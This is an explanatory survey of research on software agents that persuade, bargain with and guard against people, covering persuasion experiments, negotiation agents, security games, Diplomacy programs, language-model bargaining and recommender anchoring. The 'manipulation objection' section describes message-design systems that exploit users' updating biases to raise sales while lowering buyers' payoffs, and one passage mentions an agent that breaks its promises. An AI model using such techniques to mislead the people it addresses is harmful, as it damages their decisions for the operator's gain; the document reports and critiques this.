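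The agents tried to influence people in two games. In the game where people chose a road, the agent with the learned model earned significantly more than the equilibrium agent. In the sandwich game, it had no significant advantage. Kraus suggests that people maximise more readily when the payoff is money and the aim is to make a profit, as in the sandwich game, than when the payoff depends on travel time.

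That explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and two games that differ in many ways can't confirm it. Finding no significant advantage also doesn't show that the two agents were equally good. Kraus points out that the receiver in such games makes only one choice, while a negotiator makes many, so the receiver has fewer chances to drift from equilibrium. This would explain why equilibrium designs do better at persuasion than at bargaining.

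### A recommendation that people should have followed

The sender in these examples gains at the receiver's expense, but Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, studied a sender who wants to help. They put 2,600 people into groups of four. Each person asked for option A or option B, and each option had room for two. A computer then went through the group in random order and gave people their choice if there was still room. Option A was worth 300 points to everyone. B's value was drawn separately for each person, with a 20% chance of 100 points, a 60% chance of 300 and a 20% chance of 500.

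One group of participants learned exactly what B was worth to them, and another received no further information. A third received private recommendations from the computer, which used everyone's values to choose the split with the highest total for the group.

A rational person should follow this recommendation even if they care only about themselves, because it contains information about what B is worth to them. Before hearing it, they expect B to be worth 300 points, the same as A. The payoffs imply that B is worth about 374 points on average to someone the computer sends to B, and about 226 to someone it sends to A. Following the recommendation therefore gains about 74 points on average. If everyone follows it, the group gets the highest total possible. That does not always happen when people know their own values, because those near the front of the queue may take a place that someone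 else needed more.

Only 74% of people followed the recommendation. Groups that received it earned 1,262 points on average, more than the 1,195 earned by groups with no information. Groups with full information earned 1,278, and the 16-point difference could easily be due to chance. The recommendation did not have its predicted advantage over full information.

In a second scenario, B was worth 100 points less in every case. Someone steered to B should then expect it to be worth about 274 points, and should choose A, which is worth 300. Yet 38% of those steered to B still chose it. Groups with full information earned 1,077 points, compared with 1,031 for groups with recommendations and 1,010 for groups with neither.

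Dasgupta and colleagues had checked in theory how the design would perform under several departures from the benchmark. It should have worked with any degree of risk aversion, as long as people did not cling too strongly to their initial beliefs. To explain its failure, they favor the view that people misunderstood the game, since 63% got at least one comprehension question wrong. People who made such errors did choose worse in the second scenario, but the errors made no detectable difference in the first, where the policy should have worked.

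People's written explanations suggest another reason. Most said they had weighed the safety of A against the risk of B, and few mentioned learning anything about B from the recommendation. They seem to have treated it only as an opinion about what to do, though it was also evidence of B's value. A designer could test this by stating the inference in the message, for example "B is probably worth more to you than A".

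### Words and numbers

The urn experiments stated everything in percentages, and people might reason better about reviews in ordinary language. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. In each of ten rounds, one participant, the expert, saw seven real reviews of a hotel with their scores out of 10 and sent one to a partner. The partner read the review but not its score, then chose between the hotel and staying at home. Staying at home paid nothing, and the hotel paid one of the seven scores, picked at random, minus 8. The expert earned a point whenever the partner chose the hotel.

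Apel and colleagues derived an equilibrium for a simplified version in which nobody learns from earlier rounds. The expert sends a review with a score above 8 whenever the hotel has one, and the partner accepts the hotel whenever the expert sends such a review. Nine of the ten hotels had one. Some of the nine were worth slightly less than 8 on average, but the average across all nine was above 8, so the partner does better by accepting them all than by staying at home.

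In a second condition, with 60 pairs, experts saw only scores and sent only a score. The pairs who used reviews behaved closer to the equilibrium prediction. Experts who sent scores were less willing to send a high one for two of the weaker hotels. Their partners accepted hotels with scores below 8 more often than partners who read reviews, although in equilibrium they would refuse.

This result suggests that equilibrium can be a good guide beyond abstract games. However, the partners who read reviews accepted 7.2 hotels out of ten on average, well short of nine. In other conditions, experts who saw both reviews and scores but sent only a score behaved much like those who sent a review, which shows that sending words was not what changed the experts' behaviour. Their behaviour may therefore depend more on what they read than on what they write.

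Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the expert in the game also doesn't commit to a rule for choosing reviews, and the partner doesn't know how the expert chooses them. The game is therefore weak evidence about inspection rules, but it does suggest that a user model fitted to numerical messages could be wrong for verbal ones.

### Repairing the design

The simplest fix is a safety margin. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, illustrate it with Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The chance of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven. An incriminating result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants.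 If the prosecutor makes the investigation strict enough to raise that belief to 0.55, the conviction rate falls only to about 55%, and a judge who makes small errors still convicts on an incriminating result.

Chen and Lin prove that when the receiver's errors are small, a sender can nearly always leave a margin for them and lose little by doing so. This requires each action open to the receiver to be the single best one in some situation. For example, convicting is best if the defendant is guilty, and acquitting is best if not. Without this condition, there may be no evidence that would make the receiver strictly prefer the action the sender wants, and then no margin is possible.

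The guarantee's main attraction is that it covers any kind of error, including logit noise and inaccurate updating. It is less useful when errors are large. At θ = 5, the formula treats the logit buyer as someone who picks an option within 0.46 of the best one at least 80% of the time. This guarantees the seller sales of only about 44% of its products, compared with 80% in the original theory and the 51% it can get by using the logit model.

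Other repairs replace the perfect receiver with a specific user model. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang studied receivers who update wrongly but choose the best action given their mistaken belief. They showed that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works for a large class of such mistakes. The method is to graph the sender's payoff at each belief the receiver might hold, then find the straight line between two points on the graph that is highest at the prior. That line gives the best rule. For the seller, the line runs from no sales at a belief of 0 to certain sales at 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.4 is 0.8, the probability of a sale.

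When the receiver's error is a known function of the correct belief, the sender can account for it when choosing a message. Suppose buyers move only 80% of the way from their prior to the correct belief. They reach 0.5 when the correct belief is 0.525, so the seller aims for 0.525 and sells 76% of its products. For this to work, the seller must know the bias exactly, and buyers must still respond sharply at 0.5. The workers in Tang and Ho's experiment did not respond that sharply.

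Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, assumed the opposite, that receivers update correctly but choose by the logit rule. When the receiver has two possible actions and the sender's payoff depends only on which one the receiver takes, the sender does best, at any level of noise, by grouping the best cases under one favourable message and revealing each of the others truthfully. The less noisy the receiver's choices, the more cases the sender puts into the favourable group, and so the less it reveals.

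A perfect receiver rejects every case outside the group, so it makes no difference how the sender describes those cases. The description does matter for a logit receiver, because at low beliefs the share of buyers who buy climbs faster and faster as the belief rises. A seller who separates the mediocre products from the hopeless ones therefore gains more sales of the mediocre ones than it loses of the others. When there are many grades of quality, a seller who labels all these products "failed" can lose a large part of its sales.

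Feng and colleagues also prove that a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's precision can always earn at least half of what the best rule would earn, by using the rule computed for a perfect receiver and revealing the poor cases truthfully. In the inspection example, this sells 40%, compared with 51% under the best rule. There is no such guarantee when the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, as for a video platform that earns more from some videos than from others. Half may also be too little for a business, so the result is more useful as a limit on the loss than as a reason to skip testing.

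### Learning the receiver from data

*Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) combines a flexible user model with an automatic search for the best message. Its system, HAIDNet, is a neural network that takes the prior and both sides' payoffs and returns a rule for sending messages. During training, the system predicts how receivers would respond to each rule and adjusts the network to increase the sender's average payoff. The prediction can come from a formula or from a second network trained on people's choices.

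The researchers first had 100 online workers make 20 purchase decisions each, after seeing the result of an imperfect product inspection. The rational benchmark correctly predicted 56% of held-out choices, barely better than chance. Tang and Ho's model predicted 73.5%, and a neural network predicted 77%.

They then ran the test that Tang and Ho had left out. They randomly assigned 200 new workers to one of four kinds of message rule: random rules, rules computed for a perfect receiver, rules computed from Tang and Ho's model, and rules from HAIDNet's neural network. HAIDNet's rules earned the sender the most, and both sets of rules based on a user model did significantly better than those for a perfect receiver. This is the strongest evidence that replacing the perfect receiver improves a message in practice, because the new workers' choices had not shaped the rules. Still, there were only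 about 50 workers for each kind of rule, and they came from the same marketplace and did the same task as the first group.

A wrong user model can also reduce a rule's payoff substantially. In the researchers' simulations with three states and three actions, a rule built for one level of noise sometimes achieved less than 70% of the best rule's payoff when the receiver's real level was very different.

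A sender who deals with the same receiver repeatedly may be able to learn the receiver's bias without a separate study. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) considers a receiver who always moves the same unknown fraction of the way from the prior to the correct belief. The sender sees only what the receiver does. Suppose the fraction is 80%, so the seller should aim for a correct belief of 0.525. If the seller aims for 0.6, the buyer still buys, but the seller loses about ten percentage points of sales. If it aims for 0.51, the buyer never buys. The algorithm therefore starts with cautious messages and moves carefully towards the limit.

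The algorithm's total loss, compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start, grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of interactions. Going from a thousand interactions to a million adds about as much loss as going from a million to a trillion, and no algorithm can do better. The result assumes that the bias stays the same. If the buyer also chose noisily, each test would be harder to interpret, because a single refusal could be a mistake.

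With a biased receiver, a sender can also gain by repeating itself. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models receivers who get several signals in a row and update wrongly after each one. Some of them get closer to the correct belief with every repetition, even when a perfect reasoner would learn nothing more. For example, a buyer might start with a belief of 0.4 and see evidence that should raise it to 0.55, but move only halfway there each time. The first message raises the belief to 0.475, and a reminder raises it to about 0.51, which is enough to buy. A designer who assumed a perfect reader would see no point in sending the reminder.

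### The manipulation objection

A more accurate user model also makes it easier to manipulate people. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the receivers who got HAIDNet's messages had the lowest average payoff of the four groups, 0.532, while the sender's payoff was highest with that group. The researchers raise this objection, noting that senders tend to be companies, platforms and governments, which have more information and power than the people they address.

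Information can't harm a perfect reasoner on average, because such a person can always ignore it. In the original inspection example, buyers end up exactly as well off as they would be without an inspection. People who update wrongly lose this protection. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people adjust too much on weak evidence, and a pass from a lax inspection is weak evidence. Suppose buyers adjust their beliefs one and a half times as much as they should. A seller who knows this can pass 76% of the bad products and still persuade everyone who sees a pass to buy, which raises sales from 80% to 86%. Buyers then make the right choice only 54% of the time, compared with 60% if they never bought anything.

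Tailored messages can have a similar effect on people who differ from others only in being easier to convince. Suppose half of the buyers buy when they think a product has a 50% chance of being good, and the rest need 80%. If the seller must use one inspection for everyone, it does best with one where products that pass have an 80% chance of being good. It then sells 50% of the products, and the easily convinced buyers choose correctly 90% of the time. If the seller can tell the two groups apart, it can use a laxer inspection for the easily convinced buyers. Sales rise to 65%, but those buyers choose correctly only 60% of the time.

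The objection does not apply to every departure, though. A seller who learns only that buyers are noisy has a reason to tell them more. In the first example, taking noise into account moves the seller's target from 0.5 to 0.68, and logit buyers then choose correctly 78% of the time instead of 60%. The better forecast of behaviour helps both sides because it removes the seller's reason to leave buyers nearly indifferent. The objection is strongest against models that capture the direction of people's mistakes or identify who makes them.

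When the receiver's errors are small and Chen and Lin's condition holds, no message earns the sender much more than the sender could earn from a receiver who reasons perfectly. But Chen and Lin also found a case in which the sender does much better against a receiver who is still learning how to respond. This matters for new users, who are learning what a system's messages mean while its operator already has data on thousands of other users.

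Yu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the behavioural data that goes into a user model, a technique called differential privacy. It can hide what any one person did, but it is designed to leave population averages intact, so a sender could still learn and exploit a mistake that most people share. They also suggest regulation that restricts which messages senders may use.

Such a restriction need not hurt the sender much. If a regulator required the seller in the first example to aim for a belief of 0.8 instead of 0.68, logit buyers would choose correctly 88% of the time instead of 78%, and sales would fall from 51% to 48%. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would need data on outcomes for receivers as well as senders. Yu and colleagues measured both, but a company that tests its messages only on sales would have no data on receivers' outcomes.

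## Agents that bargain with people or guard against them

An agent designed around an equilibrium has to predict whether a negotiator will refuse, make a counteroffer, threaten, stall or walk away. Kraus surveyed about a dozen agents that Kraus and co-workers had built to deal with people. Most of the bargaining agents that followed an equilibrium did badly, but one did very well.

### A fishing dispute

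In March 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler in the North Atlantic. *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) models the dispute as a game between two negotiators. They negotiated the season's total catch, between 1 and 54 tons. Each extra ton gave Spain 10 points and took 5 from Canada. They could also agree on side issues, such as how many Spanish ships Canada would pay to retire. Either country could end the talks by using force, which had a worse expected result for both than the available deals. If they reached no deal within ten periods of seven minutes, the existing situation continued.

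The agent's strategy came from a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach, including points they would never reach if everyone followed the plan. The designer finds it by working backwards from the deadline, asking at each step which deals both sides would prefer to waiting or using force. In trial runs, the agent followed this plan exactly, proposing the same deal throughout the talks and never compromising. People became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement, though Kraus and colleagues give no figures for these runs.

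People expect a concession in return for a concession, and someone who gets none may prefer no deal. A rational partner would not mind getting none, because they would care only about the terms of the deal.

Kraus and colleagues kept the equilibrium as a target and added rules of thumb. The agent now opened with a demand above its target, to leave room to concede, and accepted deals that fell short of the target by up to a fixed margin. It assumed people would keep promises even when nothing forced them to. If a partner's threats suggested they were about to use force, the agent could strike first.

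The researchers tested this version in 45 games with computer science students. When the agent played Spain and reached a deal, it scored 845 points on average, compared with 723 for students who played Spain against other students. When it played Canada, it scored 607, about the same as the students' 612. In 48 more games at the University of Maryland, the agent always played Spain and scored nearly the same as before. The tests did not compare the revised agent with the original, so it is unclear which of the added rules mattered.

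Deals with the agent were also worth more to the two sides together, about 1,440 points compared with 1,336 for deals between students. Retiring ships helped both countries, so they should always have agreed on the maximum of 20. The agent always got all 20, but students playing each other agreed on 13.5 on average, which lowered Canada's score by about 18 points and Spain's by about 36.

When playing Canada, the agent did no better than people, partly because it overestimated its partner. Students playing Spain against other students accepted an average catch of 23.6 tons. The agent, whose target assumed that its partner understood how strong Spain's position was, settled for 31.2. The extra 7.6 tons lowered its score by 38 points.

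Later agents relied less on equilibrium. For negotiations over a job offer and a tobacco treaty, in which each side's preferences were private, researchers calculated an equilibrium and compared its offers with deals that people had reached with each other. The equilibrium offers were worth much less to the other side than those deals, so the researchers expected people to refuse them and never tried an agent that used the equilibrium. They built an agent that looked for offers acceptable to both sides, and then another, KBAgent, that learned from a fairly small number of past negotiations which offers people accept. KBAgent did better than people in both roles.

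KBAgent did poorly when people could type freely. People tend to settle one issue at a time, while KBAgent proposed complete deals. Its successor, NegoChat, opens with a complete offer as an anchor and then negotiates issue by issue. It got better deals than KBAgent in less time, though its partners did worse than KBAgent's. The researchers had built NegoChat on data from Israel and Egypt, and adapting it to another culture took them a lot of time and effort.

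### The last offer

Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011), in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, used Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to cross squares of the same colour. Each player had a goal square that the other could not identify for certain. Both first chose whether to reveal their goals. One player then proposed a trade, and the second player could accept it or refuse it and make one counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, the game ended without a trade.

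The agent that followed an equilibrium made very lopsided offers. When it made the last offer, it asked for a gain of 215 points and left its partner 25, and most people refused. When it made the first offer, it left its partner 219 points and kept only 20, and most people accepted.

Both offers follow from the same forecast, that people will accept a very small share in the last round. That round is an ultimatum game, so in equilibrium whoever makes the last offer takes almost everything. Working backwards, the player who makes the first offer must give the partner about as much as the partner could demand a round later. But real people refuse small shares, so the forecast was wrong about the last round. Because working backwards carries any mistake about the last step into every earlier one, the agent was also far too generous at the start.

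Peled and colleagues compared this agent with their own, SIGAL, which learned from 214 games how people respond to offers. In its user model, the probability that a person accepts rises smoothly with that person's gain and falls with the gap between the proposer's gain and theirs. Having learned both effects, SIGAL asked for about as much as people did but left its partners with more.

| | People | SIGAL |
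|---|---|---|
| Average gain when making the first offer | 87 | 111 |
| Average gain when making the last offer | 77 | 121 |
| Last offers that the partner accepted | 14% | 87% |
| Games that ended without a trade | 27% | 2% |

SIGAL scored higher than people, who scored higher than the equilibrium agent. The figures for people are rough because they come from only 22 games, but the gap in accepted last offers is too wide to be due to the small sample. A longer account of the work, *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (2014), reports that people scored significantly better when playing SIGAL than when playing each other.

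SIGAL still used what people told it. On one board, it asked for 125 points if its partner had revealed their goal and 115 if they had not.

### Promises nobody can enforce

In another version of Colored Trails, players could break their agreements. After agreeing on a trade, both players sent chips at the same time, and each could send all, some or none of what they had promised. In equilibrium nobody sends anything, because giving up chips cannot change what the other player sends. Kraus reports that in preliminary runs an agent that played this way usually failed to reach its goal.

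Many people keep such promises, and many stop trading with a partner who does not. An agent that breaks its word therefore gets some free chips at first and then loses the trades it needs. The team replaced it with PAL, an agent that learned how reliably people in each country kept their agreements and how they responded to offers. PAL beat people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel.

### The equilibrium customer that beat people

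The exception is the contract game, played by a customer and two service providers. Each provider has its own goal, and the customer can walk to either one using nine chips. The customer starts with 24 chips and each provider with 40. If the customer reaches a goal, the customer and that goal's provider each get 150 points. Every chip left at the end is worth 5 points. The players make offers over several rounds, and the providers cannot see each other's offers.

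The central move is a *commitment offer*, a trade in which the customer gives up the chips needed to reach one provider's goal and so can only go to the other's. In equilibrium, the providers bid against each other for this commitment until winning it brings almost no gain. The winner gives all 40 of its chips for 11 of the customer's. It ends with 11 chips and the 150 points, a total of 205, which is only 5 more than it started with. The customer ends with 44 chips and the 150 points, a total of 370, compared with 225 for a customer who ignores every offer and walks straight to a goal.

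*Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2017) tested the equilibrium with 500 students in Israel, the United States and China. Some games had three human players, and in others software played one of the roles.

| Customer's result | Israel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, human customer | 294 | 279 | 231 |
| Average score, equilibrium customer | 403 | 383 | 365 |
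| Human customers who reached a goal | 83% | 93% | 60% |

The equilibrium customer, which had no data about people, won by more than 100 points in every country and scored close to or above the 370 that the theory predicts. In China, the human customers did about as well as if they had never negotiated.

Part of the agent's advantage was that it always reached a goal. Human customers often failed to, even though they held the necessary chips from the start. Some gave those chips away by mistake, and others became so absorbed in bargaining that they ran out of time. But human customers who did reach a goal still averaged only 288 to 315 points, so the agent must also have struck better deals. Its typical offer left the provider 5 of the 150 bonus points. This is as lopsided as an equilibrium offer in the ultimatum game, yet about two thirds of the agent's games ended with a person accepting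 such a commitment.

The equilibrium software provider, however, had no advantage over people in either paper on this game. In the earlier one, *Human-Computer Negotiation in Three-Player Market Settings*, Haim, Gal and colleagues report that people outscored it in China and matched it in Israel. The 2017 results show no significant difference in any of the three countries.

Customers' mistakes made trading risky for the provider. A provider that gives up 40 chips for 11 gains 5 points if the customer then reaches its goal and loses 145 if not, so it gains on average only if customers arrive more than 96.7% of the time. The next table shows a provider's expected score from an accepted offer if customers failed as often as they did in the games between people. A provider that makes no trade keeps 200 points, or gets 350 if the customer reaches its goal anyway.

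| | Customers who arrive | Equilibrium offer | Expected score | Cautious offer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 40 chips | 145 | 19 chips | 250 |
| Israel | 83% | 40 chips | 180 | 26 chips | 250 |
| United States | 93% | 40 chips | 195 | 33 chips | 230 |

The cautious offers came from a second provider. It also followed an equilibrium, but one that assumed the provider was averse to risk and the customer might make mistakes, with the chance of a mistake set separately for each country. It averaged 240 points in Israel and 255 in China, compared with 200 and 220 for people in the same role. Haim and colleagues report no significant difference in the United States, where customers made mistakes least often and there was least to gain by allowing for them.

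Even the cautious provider offered more than it needed to. In 16 further games in Israel, a version that based its offers on data about what people had accepted gave 21 chips instead of 26. People accepted its commitments just as often, and it averaged 265 points.

### Why did people accept?

Haim and colleagues think people accepted such unfair offers because the providers were competing. They cite Alvin Roth and colleagues, who ran an ultimatum game and a market game in four countries. The equilibrium in both games gave almost everything to one side, but only the market results converged to it. Refusing an offer is also a weaker punishment in a market than in the ultimatum game, because a provider who refuses may only send the customer to the rival, giving up its 5 points without punishing anyone. Someone who dislikes inequality could therefore refuse an unfair offer in the ultimatum game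 and accept it in the market.

Kraus adds that the equilibrium customer could repeat its offers, while the agent in the revelation games had a single chance. Consistent with this, games lasted about ten rounds when the equilibrium customer played and about five when only people did, as if providers held out for a while before giving in.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the contract game had both competition and repeated offers. Researchers could test them separately by replacing one provider with a goal that belongs to nobody, so that the customer has the same alternative but no rival can take the deal. The same experiment could vary whether the customer can make one offer or many. If competition matters, acceptance should fall when the rival is removed, however many offers the customer can make. If repetition matters, acceptance should fall when the customer can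 make only one offer.

Such an experiment should also pay people according to their results. Haim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $12 because earlier work with Colored Trails had found that pay made little difference to how people played. But a flat fee may have made people more careless about reaching the goal, which would inflate the customer agent's lead. It also meant that refusing an insulting offer cost people no money, which makes the high acceptance rate more surprising.

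### Guarding against an attacker

In a *security game*, a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how often to protect each one, and an attacker who has watched the guards decides where to strike. It is a Stackelberg game, like the bus company's choice of how many passengers to check. The first system based on a security game began scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007.

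An invented airport has one patrol to guard a terminal and a car park. An attack succeeds only where the patrol is absent, and the airport then loses 10 points at the terminal or 4 at the car park. Suppose first that the attacker gains exactly what the airport loses. The airport's best plan is to guard the terminal five days in seven and the car park on the other two. Its average loss is then the same whether the attacker chooses the terminal (10 × 2/7 = 2.86) or the car park (4 × 5/7 = 2.86), so the attacker's mistakes can't hurt it. In any game between two players whose interests are exactly opposed, an equilibrium strategy secures at least its expected result against every opponent, competent or not.

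The guarantee disappears when the two sides value the targets differently. If the attacker gains 5 points from either target, a rational attacker strikes whichever one the patrol visits less. The airport would much rather lose the car park, so it guards the terminal just over half the time, expecting an attack on the car park and a loss of about 2. But the attacker is now nearly indifferent between the targets, and if half of all attackers choose the terminal anyway, the average loss is 3.5.

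An airport that knew its attackers followed the logit rule, with a precision of 1 per point, would guard the terminal about 65% of the time and lose an average of 2.76 points. If it went back to guarding the terminal five days in seven, it would lose an average of 2.86 points against any attacker. In this example, most of the benefit comes from no longer relying on the attacker to choose perfectly, and a more exact model of the attacker adds little.

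Researchers have compared both kinds of remedy in laboratory games where people play the attacker. In 2010, James Pita and colleagues published an experiment with 218 people and 2,960 games, based on the problem at Los Angeles airport. Their method, COBRA, made two allowances. It assumed that people who have seen little of the guards' behaviour shift their estimates towards equal protection for every target. It also prepared for whichever of the attacker's near-best replies would be worst for the defender, much like the δ rule that Gan and colleagues propose. Defenders who made both allowances earned significantly more than those who planned for a perfect attacker.

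In 2011 Rong Yang and colleagues modelled the attacker with quantal response, and their defender did better than COBRA. A robust method, MATCH, then beat the quantal response defender without modelling the attacker's choices. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an unexpected attack to a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up by making it, so a mistake that loses the attacker little can do only limited damage.

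In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested an alternative to MATCH in an experiment with 547 people and 11,102 games. They kept the noisy choice rule but dropped the assumption that attackers calculate expected value. Their *subjective utility* model scores each target by a weighted sum of how often the guards protect it, the reward for a successful attack and the penalty for getting caught, with weights estimated from people's past choices. A defender using this model clearly beat MATCH against ordinary participants. Security and intelligence experts played more rationally, which narrowed its lead over MATCH, but it still did better than a defender that assumed attackers were perfectly rational.

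These studies are good evidence that a defender should not plan for a perfect attacker. They are weaker evidence for any single model, because the best-performing model changed each time a new method appeared. The attackers were also volunteers choosing among a handful of targets for small sums, whereas a real attacker may prepare for months.

Field evidence is scarce because attacks are rare and no agency will leave an airport badly guarded to create a control group. Fare evasion is easier to study because it happens every day. On the Los Angeles metro, the team compared patrol schedules computed from a security game with random schedules that officers could adjust using what they knew about conditions that day. Kraus reports that the computed schedules did significantly better. Patrols often fall behind, for instance when an officer stops to write a ticket, and the computed schedules allowed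 for such interruptions.

The trial supports game-theoretic scheduling over improvised scheduling, but it provides little evidence about the user model because it did not compare a model of rational passengers with a more realistic one. A short trial also gives passengers little time to notice a new pattern of checks and change their habits, which is the response the theory describes.

Equilibrium strategies may work better against attackers than in bargaining because an attacker makes only one choice, the same reason Kraus gave in the case of persuasion. The two sides' opposed interests probably matter too, since an attacker's mistake usually helps the defender, while a negotiator who refuses a deal out of anger hurts both sides.

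### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The method produced champions at chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players fight over Europe by writing secret orders at the same time, and players need allies to do well. By 1995, Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had built a Diplomacy program that used hand-written rules. It played well against people, but in too few games for a statistical test.

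In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It became better than the best human players at a two-player version. But in the full seven-player game, it scored less than an equal share when it played with six programs trained on records of human games, and one of those programs did much worse when it played with six copies of DORA.

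An agent trained by self-play can do badly with people even if nothing went wrong in its training. Games with several players can have many equilibria, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A program that learned to drive only among copies of itself might learn to keep left and never crash in training, but it would be dangerous in Chicago, where people keep right.

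The remedy was to keep the program's play close to people's. The researchers first trained a model to predict what people would do, then penalised the program for straying from that prediction. For a single decision, the result is a version of the logit rule,

P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(θ × U(a))

where h(a) is the probability that a person would choose option a, and θ is how strongly the program favours high payoffs over human habits. Suppose people choose one of two moves 80% of the time, and the other is worth one point more. With θ at 0, the program copies people and plays the better move 20% of the time. With θ at 1 it plays it 40% of the time, and with θ at 3 it does so 83% of the time. A move that people never make stays at zero however good it looks, because the program has no idea how human partners would react.

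Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of such a program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people in 2022. Both had a higher average score than everyone else who played more than two games. Later that year Meta presented Cicero, which combined the same approach with a language model so that it could negotiate in English. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. These programs still used equilibrium reasoning, but they based it on a forecast learned from people.

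### Language models at the bargaining table

General-purpose language models can now bargain without special training. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, play more than 80,000 games against each other. They also recruited 3,405 people online to play against one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value with every round. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. In the persuasion games, a seller described products whose quality the buyer could not see.

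The theory gives a clear forecast for the bargaining games. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that, with no deadline, the player who makes the first offer should get a share of

(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

where δ_A and δ_B are the fractions of its value that the money keeps for the first and second player with each round of delay. The second player should accept at once. If both lose 10% a round, the shares are about 53% and 47%, so moving first is only a small advantage.

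Moving first or second made a large difference for people. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role, they gained 6.6 points more on the benchmark's scale when they moved first and 17.1 points less when they moved second. They did worse than all 13 models at haggling over prices, whether buying or selling, and better than all of them in both roles of the persuasion games.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the bargaining result to anchoring. When the model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63. When a person made the first offer to a model, the correlation was 0.18. The higher correlation is close to the 0.62 that Petrowsky and colleagues found when people negotiate with each other.

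The comparison does not prove that people's judgements moved towards the offer. Anyone who accepts the first offer receives a final payoff equal to it, so a group that accepts quickly will show a high correlation between the two even if the offer has not influenced what they think is fair. Impatience, or a wish to finish a task that pays by the hour, would produce the same correlation. To separate these explanations from anchoring, researchers would need to examine the counteroffers of those who refused, or vary the model's opening offer at random.

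Another problem is that Shapira and colleagues ranked people against models using a regression that gives every player a fixed effect on the result, as if it bargained equally well against everyone. Their data contradict this. Mistral Large ranked eleventh of the 13 models when making the first offer in bargaining, yet it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the other role. The people faced only one opponent, so their scores could be quite different against another. Newer models may also bargain differently. None of the models here followed a computed equilibrium, so the results tell us more about who out-bargains whom than about whether equilibrium designs work.

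### Sorting the failures

The failures in this section have four main causes, each of which leaves different traces in the game records and needs a different fix.

| Cause | Where it happened | What a designer would see | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refuse unfair offers | Last round of the revelation games | Refusals rise as offers become more lopsided, even though refusing costs points | Learning which offers people accept |
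| The agent never moves | Fishing dispute | Talks collapse although both sides prefer a deal | Opening high and conceding within a margin |
| People follow a convention that the equilibrium leaves out | Unenforceable promises, Diplomacy | The agent does well against copies of itself and badly among people | Learning from human play and staying close to it |
| People make plain errors | Customers in the contract game | People lose points in ways that serve no purpose of theirs | Planning for a chance of error |

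These fixes cannot replace one another. People who refused 25 points in the last offer of the revelation games did so deliberately, so allowing for errors would not have made that offer succeed. The service provider's customers willingly accepted the deal and then failed to reach the goal, so a model of fairness would not have helped there.

Generosity is harder to notice than the first two causes, which make the talks fail. An agent that overrates its partner offers too much, and the partner accepts. This happened with the agent playing Canada, the first offers in the revelation games and the provider that gave 26 chips when 21 would have been enough. A designer who tracks only the share of talks that end in agreement would count all three as successes. Designers can find the excess by deliberately making some smaller offers and seeing whether people still accept them.

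## Recommendation and advice systems

A recommender that misjudges people may get more clicks as a result, and its designer can easily mistake those clicks for success. The same error is easier to notice in a bargaining agent, because people refuse its offers.

Recommenders choose which films, posts, songs or products to show each person. Most are built on the assumption that what people choose shows what they value, which economists call *revealed preference*. Under this assumption, someone who watches a video to the end or gives a film five stars must want more like it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for two minutes.

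Recommendation systems designed for rational users assume that people choose rationally. When people don't, their mistakes enter the data the system learns from, and the next round of recommendations repeats them.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many sites show a predicted rating before the user has tried the item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether that number acts as an anchor. In the first two, participants saw a predicted rating that the researchers had set or altered, watched a television programme, and rated it immediately afterwards. The third experiment used jokes and distorted the predictions by different amounts. Participants' own ratings moved towards the displayed number, and larger distortions moved them further.

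The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were probably treating the number partly as evidence. That would be sensible before watching a programme, but less so afterwards, when the question is how much they enjoyed it.

If a system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate three, and the prediction pulls the viewer's rating 30% of the way toward four, the viewer gives 3.3. The system then records an error of 0.7 stars instead of a full star, which understates its real error by 30%.

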